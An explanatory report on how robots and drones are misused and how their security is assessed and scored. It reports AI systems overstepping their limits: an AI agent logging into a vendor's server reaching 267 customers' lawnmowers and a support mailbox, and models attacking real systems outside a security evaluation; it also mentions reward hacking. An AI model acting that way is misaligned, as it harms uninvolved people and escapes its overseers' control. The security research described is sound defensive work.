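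A limit that applies to every user, a barrier at the target, or the fear of getting caught might stop an owner who wants to misuse a robot or drone. The first is usually the weakest, because the owner has the machine at home and can take as long as he likes to remove the limit.

### Smuggling and bombing

Prisons in England and Wales recorded 1,497 drone incidents in the year to March 2026, about four a day, according to the Ministry of Justice's *New measures to tackle prison drones, drugs and boost employment* (2026). The figure leaves out flights nobody noticed, and it doesn't show how many packages reached a prisoner. Much of the government's response is physical. In June it announced £35 million for the prisons most at risk, partly for heavy-duty window grilles. Technology firms can also bid for a share of up to £900,000 to test new counter-drone tools.

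Other countries have the same problem. In June 2026, US prosecutors charged 12 people with conspiring to smuggle contraband into ten federal prisons by drone, as reported in ABC News' *12 charged with allegedly using drones to smuggle contraband into prisons* (2026). In Greece, drones have dropped phones, SIM cards and weapons into prisons, and the army is now supplying equipment to stop them, according to Spider's Web's *Drony zrzucały telefony za więzienne mury. Służby postawiły tarczę* (2026).

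Mexican criminal groups fit explosives to commercial drones and use them against soldiers, police and civilians. Zarate's *Cárteles mexicanos usan drones para lanzar explosivos y transportar drogas* (2026) puts the number of affected states at 17. Counts of the attacks differ widely. A Towson University study found about 220 security incidents involving criminal groups' drones between 2021 and 2025, according to Zócalo's *Narcodrones* (2026). The Jalisco New Generation Cartel was responsible for the most. Semanario ZETA's *Más de mil ataques con drones en México* (2026) counts more than a thousand attacks. The two totals may cover different periods, or the lower one may count ten bombings in one night as a single incident.

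Official seizures at least confirm that the groups have the equipment. On 12 October 2026, Mexico's Security Cabinet announced that troops had seized 48 drones, six landmines and 36 homemade bombs in Sinaloa (The Rio Times' *Mexico Seizes 48 Drones in Sinaloa Cartel Heartland* (2026)). Flying such drones doesn't require AI, since a pilot can steer by camera. If the cartels obtained the cheap lock-on software that Ukrainian companies sell, jamming would protect their targets less.

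### Airports closed by drones, or by reports of drones

On 22 September 2025, Copenhagen Airport closed for about four hours after people reported two or three large drones nearby. Oslo's airport closed for three hours the same night, according to Cyprus Mail (2025). A senior Danish police officer blamed "a capable operator" with the will and the tools to show off, according to Virgin Radio Dubai. Two days later, Aalborg's airport closed too. *Denmark bans civil drones after more sightings* (Silk, 2025) reports that Denmark then banned all civilian drone flights for five days while it prepared to host European leaders.

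After a nine-month investigation, Danish police could neither confirm nor rule out that there had been drones at Copenhagen Airport, and they closed the case with no suspects (Jeppesen and Rasmussen, 2026, *Danish police find no proof drones caused Copenhagen Airport shutdown*). Some of the other sightings that autumn were ordinary aircraft, according to findings by the Danish broadcaster DR, summarised in DroneXL (2025).

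The evidence of drone flights is better for Denmark's military bases. In June 2026, the armed forces concluded from technical information and soldiers' reports that drones had flown over the bases several times in September 2025. They did not establish who was flying the drones.

A witness at night can easily mistake a distant airliner for a small drone nearby, because a light in a dark sky gives little clue to its distance. News of one sighting also makes more people look up. McNabb (2026) argues in *Danish Investigation Finds No Proof Drones Caused Copenhagen Airport Shutdown* that airports need radar, radio detectors and cameras that work together, and that many still have only patchy coverage.

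Without such sensors, closing the runway on weak evidence is still reasonable, because a collision could kill hundreds of people. But a false alarm can do as much damage as a real drone. Daily Sabah's *Danish police probe drone incident that shut Copenhagen Airport* reports that dozens of sightings at London's Gatwick Airport in December 2018 stranded or delayed more than 140,000 travellers.

The same doubt applies to incident counts elsewhere. Lrytas' *Prie JK karinių objektų* (2026) reports *The Independent*'s figures for drone incidents at or near British defence sites: 126 in 2024, 250 in 2025, and 340 in the 12 months to August 2026. The last two periods overlap by several months. Some of the rise may come from guards paying more attention, but it is probably too large for that to explain all of it.

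### DJI turns its barriers into warnings

DJI introduced geofencing in 2013, when many countries had few rules for drones. The system compared the drone's satellite position with a map of restricted areas, warned the pilot and blocked entry, as Fortune (2015) explained. Pilots with verified accounts could unlock some zones. In the United States, the system blocked flights over airports, power plants, emergency zones and the White House, according to heise online's *DJI no longer wants to prevent drone flights in no-fly zones*.

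DJI has since replaced the blocks with warnings that a pilot can dismiss, first in Europe in early 2024 and then in the United States in January 2025. DJI (2025) announced that all remaining no-fly zones worldwide would change from 17 November 2025, and that it would close its unlocking service in early 2026.

DJI's best argument is that its approval process caused delays. A US pilot who got instant approval from the FAA to fly near an airport still had to apply to DJI and wait for someone to review the request. That wait could be serious for a fire brigade or a search team. DJI also pointed out that its old map didn't always match the FAA's, and that regulators had not made geofencing compulsory in over a decade. They instead held the pilot responsible and required Remote ID, the broadcast that identifies a drone.

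DJI's claim that the system was always for education and never enforcement is much less convincing. In 2015 it told customers that a drone would "by default, not fly into or take off in" sensitive locations, which is enforcement in the ordinary sense. DJI also reported no evidence of increased risk after the European change, but published no figures to support this.

The timing attracted criticism too. The Droning Company's *DJI Removes No-Fly Zones* (2025) noted that a DJI drone flying without permission had just hit a firefighting aircraft. That collision happened near Los Angeles on 9 January, four days before the US update, so the update did not cause it, though it is evidence that some pilots ignore the rules. Gizmodo reported unease in the US intelligence community because DJI is Chinese-owned. Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* called the decision odd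 and quoted DJI's policy chief, Adam Welsh, as saying that Remote ID gives the authorities what they need to enforce the rules.

Remote ID mostly helps after a drone has entered the wrong airspace, and a dishonest pilot can fake the signal, whereas a block works before the drone enters. DJI could probably have kept its blocks around runways and lifted them automatically for anyone with FAA approval. That would have removed the delay for approved pilots while still keeping everyone else out.

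Still, the old blocks did little against determined owners. By 2017, hobbyists were sharing modified DJI firmware that removed the no-fly zones, and someone who builds a drone from parts can leave geofencing out. Blocks on robots can be removed too. DARKNAVY's researchers unlocked movements that Unitree had blocked on its cheaper G1. DJI's change therefore most affects pilots who are careless or don't know the rules. There are many such pilots, and a warning will stop some of them.

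### Has the pledge against armed robots held?

In October 2022, six companies published an open letter against arming general-purpose robots. Michigan Tech (2022) lists them as Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree. According to The Robot Report, videos of people arming commercial robots, including some built by the signatories, prompted the letter.

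In their letter, the companies promised not to weaponise their robots or help others to do so. They also promised to review what customers planned to do with the robots, but only "when possible", according to Kharon, a company that researches sanctions and security risks. ZME Science notes that the letter also did not explain how the companies would stop customers from arming robots, and that it accepted existing technologies that governments use for defence and law enforcement.

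Unitree's record has attracted the most attention. In May 2024, Chinese state television showed robot dogs in a joint exercise with Cambodia, at least one with an automatic rifle on its back. AOL's *Meet the Chinese army's latest weapon* reports that Unitree's name was clearly visible on an armed dog and that the company denied selling to the Chinese military. War on the Rocks identifies the armed dogs as Unitree's B1 model.

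Unitree's denial could be true. Its consumer robot dogs are sold on Amazon, and the company can't check what every buyer plans to do with them. An army could also buy through a dealer and add the rifle itself. Outsiders may never learn whether the denial is true, because new Chinese rules restrict what companies can publish about the military. Austin Wang, an analyst quoted by Kharon, thinks Unitree could not legally disclose the details even if it knew them.

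The army's use of robot dogs extends beyond the exercise. *Quadrupedal Robots on the Roof of the World*, a study of China's forces along the Himalayas, finds that the army has gradually introduced modified Unitree Go2 dogs since 2024 and now has robot dogs in all its major formations there. The study describes this as systematic adoption. However, an exercise gives little idea of how well an armed dog would work in combat.

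There is no good public evidence that any of the six companies has armed a robot itself, so they may have kept the pledge in its narrowest sense. But the pledge has failed to keep guns off general-purpose robots. It did not bind non-signatories such as Ghost Robotics, which sells robot dogs to the US and allied governments and lets those governments decide whether to arm them. Unitree did sign, but it cannot enforce the pledge on its buyers. It had over 60% of the world market for four-legged robots in 2023, according to War on the Rocks, so most of that market remains open to buyers who want to arm their robots.

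Police mostly use robots in less dramatic ways. Boston Dynamics supports the use of its Spot robot dog to inspect suspicious packages, unexploded bombs and gas leaks, according to Robotics & Automation News' *Open letter*. Sending a robot to do these jobs keeps officers out of danger. But police could also use the robot's cameras to follow a protester home, and a promise about weapons does not prevent that.

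### Humanoids on patrol

The evidence on humanoids is thin and comes almost entirely from demonstrations. At the 2026 World Robot Conference in Beijing, Chinese companies showed humanoids for military and police work, including riot control. The OECD's *China Showcases AI-Powered Humanoid Robots for Security and Policing* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes the danger as a future one. Such demonstrations show what companies hope to sell, but not whether any police force has bought the robots or whether they could stay upright in a crowd that was pushing them.

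Well-documented cases of owners using humanoid robots for crime are just as hard to find. Few people own a humanoid, and a small drone is much better for most of the crimes described here because it can fly over a wall and costs far less. The scarcity of cases is therefore weak evidence that humanoids are safe from misuse.

### The operator who can see your kitchen

A home humanoid may have a second authorised user who works for its maker. The American company 1X sells NEO, a 66-pound household robot, for $20,000 or $499 a month. NEO can open doors and fetch things by itself. If it doesn't know a chore, the owner can book a 1X employee to guide it. *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025) calls this employee a "1X Expert". The employee wears a virtual-reality headset, sees through NEO's cameras and moves its arms. The session also produces training data for the AI.

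1X's safeguards give the owner most of the control. According to Engadget's *1X Neo is a $20,000 home robot that will learn chores*, the owner chooses the task and the time, and an operator can't take over without the owner's approval. The owner can mark rooms as off limits, and 1X can blur people in the picture. Computerra's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры* (2026) adds that a ring of light on the robot's head shows when a session is under way.

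Owners have less choice than this suggests. Bernt Børnich, 1X's chief executive, said that the first buyers would have to agree to an operator seeing inside their homes. Yet 1X tells customers in its FAQ, quoted in TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* (2025), that they can opt out of helping to improve NEO. Perhaps the opt-out covers only the later use of recordings. An owner who refuses all operator sessions also gets a robot that can do fewer chores. Børnich describes privacy as a sliding scale, on which NEO works better the more data its owner gives up, according to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*.

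The number of people with access could grow quickly. 1X's *NEO Factory* (2026) reports that the company took 10,000 preorders in five days. If each of those customers booked one hour a week, 1X would need 250 operators working 40 hours a week. Each would have a valid login, so encryption would not stop a dishonest operator from memorising where a family keeps its jewellery. 1X would have to rely on vetting, supervision and records of each session.

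Kathleen McGee, a privacy lawyer interviewed by TechRadar, warns that police could demand recordings with a warrant and that intruders could steal them. She adds that once a company has trained a model on someone's data, removing the influence of that data is virtually impossible.

Nobody outside 1X has had much chance to test the safeguards. In April 2026, the company was still giving priority to its own employees, who were testing the robots at home, and it promised the first customer deliveries for later that year. The safeguards also depend on the consent of the owner, who has the app, while a partner, a child or a cleaner may not. An owner who wanted to watch them could book a session or leave the cameras on, and a visitor who doesn't know what the light means would not know that a stranger was watching through the robot.

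## How do researchers look for flaws, and what has AI changed?

Outsiders could not test 1X's safeguards while the company's staff had most of the NEO robots. Once a robot is on general sale, a researcher can buy one and look for flaws without the maker's help. AI agents can now do part of that work, although most of the evidence that they can do it on robots comes from companies that sell robot security.

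### The steps of an assessment

Researchers start with a threat model to decide which tests are worth the time. For a powered exoskeleton, a motorised frame that helps someone walk, the most likely attacker is a stranger within Bluetooth range, and the worst outcome is a motor that pushes the wearer's leg the wrong way. For a robot lawnmower, theft and the stored map of the garden matter more. Alias Robotics has published a method for this work, the Robot Security Framework, which covers a robot's physical parts, network, firmware and applications.

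They then open the casing, identify the chips and look for the debugging connectors that engineers used during development. These connectors, or the storage chip, may let them copy the robot's software, as Alias did with the G1.

Reading the software is the safest step, because the robot can stay switched off. The phone app is often the easiest part to get, since anyone can download it. A program called a decompiler turns the app back into something close to the original code. Researchers look for built-in passwords, lists of commands the robot accepts, and missing security checks.

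Next, researchers switch the robot on and record its network traffic to see what it actually sends, since the code shows only what it could send. Encryption hides the contents of the traffic but not its destination or amount.

Researchers wait until then to test the flaws they suspect. A robot may move unexpectedly, so a careful team lifts the robot's wheels off the ground or hangs it from a frame, keeps people out of reach, and has a switch that cuts power to the motors without relying on the software under test. The test should have as small an effect as possible, such as restarting the robot. Owning a robot doesn't entitle a researcher to attack the maker's servers or other customers' machines.

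Finally, researchers tell the maker before they tell the public. VicOne, which sells robot security, asks in its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* for a detailed technical description and a working demonstration of the flaw. Many researchers also set a deadline. Alias Robotics gives makers 90 days, and its *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database* argues that such pressure shortens the time attackers have to use a flaw. A deadline works if the maker can produce a fix in time, but if the fix needs new hardware, as with the G1's controller link, publication leaves owners exposed.

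### One AI agent and three robots

In March 2026, Alias and IOActive published *Cybersecurity AI*, a study of how much of this work an AI agent can do. They tested CAI, an open-source agent that Alias built, on a Hookii lawnmower, a Hypershell exoskeleton and a HOBOT window cleaner. The study is separate from the 2025 paper on the G1, whose title starts the same way.

The researchers gave the agent each robot's product name and, according to IOActive, access to the machine, but no manuals or earlier research. The agent looked for radios and network connections, tested them for weaknesses and built working exploits where it could. People guided it throughout and intervened for safety reasons when tests reached the makers' cloud servers. The researchers rated the severity of the findings themselves.

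| Robot | Critical | High | Medium | Low | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hookii lawnmower | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Hypershell exoskeleton | 9 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| HOBOT window cleaner | 3 | 7 | 5 | 2 | 17 |
| All three | 16 | 14 | 6 | 2 | 38 |

Most of the serious flaws came from a lack of basic protections. The exoskeleton and the window cleaner accepted Bluetooth connections from any device, and neither checked that an update came from its maker. The lawnmower gave root access to anyone on the same network.

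Some of these flaws could hurt people. The window cleaner executed 16 commands without a login, including motor commands, so the researchers think an attacker could switch off its suction while it clings to a window, though they don't describe testing this. According to IOActive's summary, the exoskeleton accepts commands from up to 70 metres away, but the study gives that distance only for the window cleaner, based on a data sheet.

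The total of 38 is a little high. The researchers inferred two of the exoskeleton's flaws from its app's code without building an exploit, and one of the window cleaner's from a chip's usual settings. Another flaw appeared only once. Two more are failures to meet European privacy rules. These failures matter, but they don't give anyone access to a robot. Some of the other 32 overlap. For example, two of the lawnmower entries describe its unencrypted traffic.

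### From one lawnmower to 267

The lawnmower produced the most serious result. With root access to the mower, the agent found the login it used for Hookii's message server. Every Hookii mower used the same login. The server's management page still had its default administrator password. From there the agent could list 267 connected mowers and confirm that it could send commands to any of them. The study doesn't describe a command sent to a customer's mower.

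The mower the team tested reported its location every 30 seconds without encryption and stored 456 megabytes of 3D maps of the property. It also had its own mobile connection, which the owner had no documented way to switch off, so blocking the mower on the home Wi-Fi would not have stopped the reports. The agent found that an outside computer had stayed connected to Hookii's server for 49 days and downloaded about 725 megabytes. The researchers did not establish whether the computer belonged to an intruder or to someone working for Hookii.

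When Alias tested the G1 in 2025, it stopped its agent before it could log in to Unitree's cloud with the robot's credentials. This time the agent logged in to Hookii's server, and the team retrieved the 20 most recent messages from Hypershell's support mailbox. That made the evidence stronger, but the customers whose data was there had not agreed to take part.

Human supervision matters more as agents become more capable. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes recent incidents in which AI systems, asked only to complete a security evaluation, attacked real systems outside it. An agent that did this from Hookii's server could have reached 267 other people's lawnmowers.

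### How much of this was the AI?

According to the study, the agent worked for about 7 hours in total on all three robots, against an estimated 33 hours for human experts, which would make it nearly five times as fast. That saving is useful but falls far short of the abstract's claim that the agent replaced "months" of research.

Even the factor of five is uncertain, since the researchers did not measure either figure under controlled conditions. The only separate human assessment they mention took about 5 hours on the exoskeleton and gave similar results, which suggests that its flaws were easy for experts to find anyway. Laflamme and Ruikai Peng, who both worked on the study, had earlier spent seven days on a Go2 robot dog, but they wanted a harder attack, one that would survive a restart and that they could trigger from the robot's own controller.

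The study's main claim is that anyone with such a tool can now hack robots, but the study lacks the comparison needed to test this. Its operators were professionals, including Lucas Apa, who was already hacking robots in 2017. A fair test would give the same robots to beginners with the agent, beginners without it and experts without it. The study is also inconsistent about who found the flaws. The abstract says the agent found all 38 "in an automated manner", but the section on the exoskeleton says the researchers found its flaws with the agent's support.

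Both companies gain if robot makers worry about AI, since Alias sells a defence product that the study discusses and IOActive sells assessments. Their interest is a reason to doubt the estimate of what humans would have needed, but it casts little doubt on the flaws, which other people could check on the same robots.

### Newer models on other targets

Log entries in the study date from December 2025, so the agent probably ran on models that are now about a year old. Recent tests on ordinary computers suggest that newer models would do better.

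The UK's AI Security Institute built a simulated company network without planting a way in and had the network's security design reviewed, according to its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. The fastest attempt took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a set-up error gave the models a head start.

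There were no robots in the network. But robot makers have company networks too, and some of these networks connect to servers that can command or update a whole fleet. Someone who broke into one of those networks wouldn't need to find a flaw in the robot.

AI is also getting better at finding logic bugs, in which software does the wrong thing without crashing. The cloud services that gave access to other people's DJI vacuums and G1 keys had flaws of this kind. Fuzzing, which looks for crashes, would miss them because the server runs normally while it gives data to the wrong person. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compares four ways of using language models to find logic bugs and finds that the simplest worked best. Claude, Anthropic's model, found 11 of 21 known bugs when the researchers simply pointed it at the code, according to Modern Robotics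 & A.I. It also found new ones, including more than a hundred in one part of the Linux kernel. Claude missed the other ten known bugs, so software may still have flaws when such a tool reports none.

### Proofs instead of tests

Defenders can use the same models to prove that some kinds of flaw are absent. Testing can't do this, because there are too many possible inputs. A message of only ten bytes has 256¹⁰ possible values, or about 1.2 × 10²⁴. At a million tests a second, trying them all would take about 38 billion years. Good testing tools concentrate on inputs likely to reveal flaws, but still leave almost all possible inputs untried. A mathematical proof can cover every input at once, and a computer can check each step.

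Formal verification proofs used to take experts years to write. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude wrote them for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the verification company Theorem. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

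EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the proofs for the 123 libraries apply only to 239 test programs built from them, with inputs under 64 megabytes, on a mathematical model of a Linux computer with one type of processor. Within those limits, the programs cannot crash or misuse memory. The guarantee does not extend to code that no test program reaches.

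None of this was robot software. A similar proof could have ruled out the buffer overflow that Laflamme used on the G1, since that was a memory error. It would have done little for the three robots in the March study, because only two of the 38 findings are possible memory or number-handling errors in a maker's own code, and the researchers confirmed neither. A program proved to be memory-safe can still accept the same password on every lawnmower. A proof could also cover the property "only the owner can control this mower", but a maker who had thought to specify that would probably not have given every mower the same password.

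### What a list of known flaws leaves out

Alias and IOActive tried to contact all three makers before publishing. Hypershell replied that it was "not pursuing vulnerability disclosure reports or external security research submissions". The study reports no reply from Hookii or HOBOT and records no fixes.

The researchers then decided not to request CVE numbers. They argue that the register mainly gives researchers credit and does little to get robots fixed, and they point out that in 2024 the US database left 93.4% of new entries unanalysed for months. The complaint is reasonable, but without CVE numbers, a company that checks its equipment against the register will find nothing about these 38 flaws.

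The public database of robot flaws that hackers opened in December 2026 may fill some of the gap. It belongs to the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference, and VicOne helped build it. VicOne's *As Robots Move Into Critical Missions* calls the community vendor-neutral, but the community's own description on CTFtime, a site that lists hacking contests, names VicOne's researchers as the organisers.

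Modern Robotics & A.I. reports the first analysis, which uses data up to 16 November.

| Records | Finding | Number |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,134 assessed | An attacker could use the flaw over a network or from nearby | 897 (79%) |
| All 1,134 assessed | An attacker would have to touch the hardware | 8 (under 1%) |
| 255 on robots | The flaw works over a network, with no login and no action by the user | 167 (65%) |
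| 255 on robots | The flaw could seriously affect physical safety, in the community's judgement | 81 (32%) |
| 255 on robots | There is confirmed evidence of a fix | 127 (50%) |

The figure of 167 says more about robots than the 79% does, because most of the 1,134 records concern drones or AI software.

The number of recorded flaws is a poor measure of how many exist. Researchers favour robots they can afford, such as Unitree's. A maker that welcomes reports will collect more entries than one that rejects them, even if its robots are safer. If AI makes searching easier, the count will rise even when the robots haven't changed.

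Contests also can't show how many flaws a robot on sale has, because their results depend on how hard the organisers make the challenges. At DEF CON 34 in August 2026, VicOne ran a contest on a simulated robot, with challenges in AI models, cameras, cloud services, communications and onboard electronics. It counted 25 solutions by 16 teams (VicOne, 2026). The teams solved nearly every core challenge, and only an advanced one on encryption and firmware went unsolved.

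Two separate assessments of the same robot could give a rough estimate. If one team finds *a* flaws, another finds *b*, and *m* appear on both lists, the total is about

*a* × *b* / *m*.

Suppose one team finds 12 flaws and the other finds 10, with 6 in common. Together they have found 16, and the formula gives 12 × 10 / 6 = 20, so about four remain undiscovered. The method assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find and that the teams work independently. In practice both teams will notice an open Bluetooth connection within minutes, which inflates *m* and makes the estimate too low. Two teams did examine the Hypershell exoskeleton, but the study doesn't give the number of flaws they had in common.

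## How is a robot's security scored?

A count of flaws treats a leaked serial number the same as a flaw that lets a stranger steer the robot. To decide which flaws to fix first, companies usually rate each one from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). FIRST, a US-based association of security response teams, maintains the system. Scores from 4.0 to 6.9 are medium, 7.0 to 8.9 are high, and 9.0 or above are critical.

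### From a flaw to a number

An analyst using version 3 of CVSS answers a fixed set of questions, and each answer has a number. Four concern how easy the flaw is to exploit: how close the attacker has to be (*v*), how complicated the attack is (*x*), what access the attacker needs beforehand (*p*) and whether a user has to help (*u*). Three concern the damage to confidentiality (*c*), integrity (*i*) and availability (*a*), meaning whether the attacker can read data, change it or make the system unusable. For a flaw whose effects stay within one system, the score is

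8.22 × *v* × *x* × *p* × *u* + 6.42 × [1 − (1 − *c*) × (1 − *i*) × (1 − *a*)],

rounded up to one decimal place, with a maximum of 10.

In *Towards an open standard for assessing the severity of robot security vulnerabilities*, Mayoral Vilches, Gil-Uriarte and colleagues (2018) score a flaw in a small educational humanoid from Robotis. The robot accepted joint commands over a network without a password. The first part of the formula gives 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89. The attacker can change and disable everything but learns nothing secret, so the second part gives 6.42 × (1 − 1 × 0.44 × 0.44) = 5.18. The total rounds up to 9.1, which is rated critical.

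None of the seven questions is about whether the robot could hurt someone, so a toy and a factory arm with the same flaw get the same score. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) places threats to life and the number of affected customers outside the scope of CVSS. A flaw therefore gets the same score whether it affects one lawnmower or 100,000.

CVSS version 3 gives attacks that require touching the machine a value of 0.2, compared with 0.85 for attacks over the internet. The low value makes sense for a server in a locked room, but anyone can touch a robot that greets passengers at an airport.

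### Adding physical harm

Mayoral Vilches's team, which included Cerrudo and Apa, proposed the Robot Vulnerability Scoring System (RVSS) to correct this. It keeps most of the CVSS formula and adds a safety value to the damage part. In the simple formula above, possible harm to people adds about 2.7 points, and possible harm to the surroundings adds about 1.2. RVSS also raises the value for physical access from 0.2 to 0.62 if the robot works in a public place, which can add another 1.9 points.

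The researchers scored four flaws with both systems.

| Flaw | CVSS 3.0 | RVSS |
|---|---|---|
| Robotis's educational humanoid accepts commands without a password | 9.1 | 7.7 |
| VGo, a wheeled robot for video calls, runs commands from an attacker nearby | 8.8 | 10 |
| Universal Robots' factory arms have a buffer overflow that gives root access | 10 | 10 |
| A program in ROS 2, the robot middleware, fails to quit | 0 | 5.9 |

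The humanoid's lower score is reasonable because the robot can do little damage and an attacker would normally have to get into the owner's home to reach it.

The VGo's score of 10 is harder to defend. Mayoral Vilches and colleagues write that this slow robot poses little danger to people, yet it scores the same as a factory arm whose safety functions an attacker could switch off. Serious flaws already score close to 10 in CVSS, which leaves little room to separate them by physical harm.

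RVSS also counts a flaw as more exploitable the longer ago someone reported it, to penalise makers that leave it unfixed. A flaw's age may reflect how the maker handles flaws, but it doesn't make the injuries the flaw could cause any worse. The paper also gives three different values (1.1, 1.2 and 1.3) for a flaw between one and three years old.

The ROS 2 comparison depends mostly on the analyst's choices. The researchers assumed that an attacker could use the bug to take over a robot, but they recorded no damage to integrity. A takeover surely damages integrity, and rating that damage as high would raise the CVSS score from 0 to 6.5, above the RVSS score of 5.9.

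RVSS doesn't seem to have replaced CVSS, even among the people who developed RVSS. In 2026, IOActive, which contributed to RVSS, used a CVSS score of 10.0 to describe the Hookii lawnmower flaw that gave root access without a login.

### A safety label outside the score

FIRST added safety to CVSS in version 4.0, released in November 2023. According to SecurityWeek, FIRST called this a key enhancement for industrial and connected devices. A maker can now attach an optional safety label to a flaw, but the label never changes the score. Safety affects the score only if the robot's owner recalculates it for the place where the robot works.

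Few published scores account for the owner's environment. *Vulnerability Metrics*, from the US National Vulnerability Database, explains that the database supplies only the base score, which describes the flaw itself, and warns that CVSS does not measure risk. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* strongly recommends that owners add details of their own environment. A hospital with a security team might do this for a robot that lifts patients, but a family with a humanoid almost certainly won't.

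The label is also coarse. In CERT/CC's *Safety*, "present" covers major injuries, one death and several deaths, which are three of the four injury categories in an industrial safety standard. The fourth, minor injuries, counts as "negligible". A flaw that could break one person's leg therefore gets the same label as one that could kill ten people.

### Listing threats before anyone finds a flaw

CVSS and RVSS can only score known flaws, but a company designing a robot has to consider attacks that nobody has tried. It can look for these with STRIDE, a checklist of six kinds of threat that Kohnfelder and Garg introduced at Microsoft. Analysts usually draw a diagram of how data moves through the system, then check each part or connection for all six.

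The table applies STRIDE to an imaginary hospital robot that carries medicines in a locked drawer.

| Threat | Example for the hospital robot |
|---|---|
| Spoofing: posing as someone else | A thief sends an unlock order that appears to come from a nurse |
| Tampering: changing data or software | Someone alters the map, and the robot goes to the wrong ward |
| Repudiation: denying an action | A nurse denies opening the drawer, and the log can't settle the matter |
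| Information disclosure: leaking data | An outsider reads a patient's chart through the robot's camera |
| Denial of service: blocking use | Someone floods the network, and the robot stops in a corridor |
| Elevation of privilege: gaining more access than allowed | A visitor turns a guest account into root access |

STRIDE helps a team notice threats it might have forgotten, such as a missing log. But *TRACE* (2026), which surveys such methods, points out that STRIDE doesn't rank threats, produces unmanageably long lists for complex systems and ignores whether the person acting had permission. The analysis could easily miss a nurse who steals medicine with her own login. *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (2026) adds that STRIDE's six categories don't describe how an attacker would carry out a threat.

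The list of threats also depends on what the diagram includes. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) notes that the official ROS 2 threat model includes debugging ports, unsecured message networks and update channels. It also warns that even a correctly secured message network can lose its keys if someone tampered with the installation tools beforehand. An analyst who left the engineers' computers out of the diagram would probably miss this threat.

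### Attack trees

An attack tree shows how someone could carry out one of these threats. The attacker's goal is at the top, and each branch breaks it down into smaller steps. For the hospital robot, with invented chances of success, a small tree might look like this:

- **Open the drawer without permission**, by either of two routes:
  - Use a stolen nurse's PIN: 10%
  - Send a forged order, which takes two steps:
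    - Join the robot's wireless network: 20%
    - Get the robot to accept the false message: 50%

The forged order needs both steps, so its chance is 0.2 × 0.5 = 10%. The attacker needs only one of the two routes, so the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − 0.1) × (1 − 0.1) = 19%. Suppose the maker adds a check on each message that cuts the 50% to 5%. The forged order then works 1% of the time, but the total falls only to 10.9%, because the stolen PIN still works 10% of the time. The hospital should protect the PIN next, since even a perfect message check would only bring the total down to 10%.

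The calculation assumes that the routes are independent. If nurses keep both the PIN and the Wi-Fi password on their phones, one stolen phone could open both routes.

Researchers have used both methods on drones. *AegisShield* (2025) uses generative AI to produce STRIDE lists. For a drone system, its list includes a false operator, false GPS signals, stolen passwords and altered firmware. Each entry includes an assumption, such as that the drone can navigate only by GPS, so an engineer can strike out threats that don't apply. The tool also lists missing details, including software versions and the results of earlier security tests.

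*Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) used published research to generate a complete attack tree for a drone. It highlights three paths an attacker could readily follow: disturbing the gyroscope with electromagnetic interference, sending false GPS signals, and altering the positions that drones in a swarm send each other. The paper's method rates the feasibility as high and the impact as major, but these ratings are not measured success rates.

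*A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* ranks attacks on drones by probability and impact. *Unfolding Challenges in Securing and Regulating Unmanned Air Vehicles* gives separate ratings for how much an attack disrupts the mission, whether the drone can recover, and how hard the attack is to notice. Separate ratings are more useful to a pilot than one number, because an attack that ends a mission but lets the drone land safely calls for a different response from one that makes it crash.

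### Seven layers, 39 attacks and 35 defences

The August 2025 review of 89 humanoid-security studies, by researchers at Ben-Gurion University in Israel, also contains a method for scoring the security of a complete humanoid. The review sorts 39 kinds of attack and 35 defences into a seven-layer model.

| Layer | Attacks | Defences | One experiment the review cites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | 5 | 5 | Researchers made wireless chargers overheat by tampering with their power supply |
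| Sensing and perception | 5 | 5 | Printed patches hid people from a camera's detection software |
| Data processing | 4 | 4 | A specially made image caused a memory error in common vision software |
| Middleware | 4 | 4 | A small number of unfinished connections disrupted a whole ROS system |
| Decision-making | 11 | 7 | One participant in a shared training project put a backdoor in the common model |
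| Application | 5 | 5 | One malicious program overloaded a cloud service and slowed robots to 4 to 5 centimetres a second |
| Social interface | 5 | 5 | A Pepper robot got every participant to plug in an unknown USB device |

The layers make it easier to see what an assessment has left out. A company that tests only its app and network has not examined the charger or the robot's ability to persuade people.

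Much of the evidence comes from cars, drones, factory arms and ordinary electronics. Humanoids use similar parts, so many of the attacks would probably carry over, but the review can't establish how often they would work. Some entries also overlap. Two of the 11 attacks on decision-making cite the same experiment on a robot arm. Another of the 11, reward hacking, needs no attacker. It occurs when a robot learns to earn its training reward without doing its job, as in the review's example of a household robot that spins beside its charger because it is rewarded for staying active.

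### How RISK-MAP calculates a score

The Ben-Gurion team's scoring method, RISK-MAP, estimates how much of the danger from the 39 attacks a robot's defences remove. The steps are:

1. **Rate each attack.** Its severity is its likelihood multiplied by its impact, both between 0 and 1. An impact of 0.8 means a danger to people or property, and 1.0 means a catastrophe.
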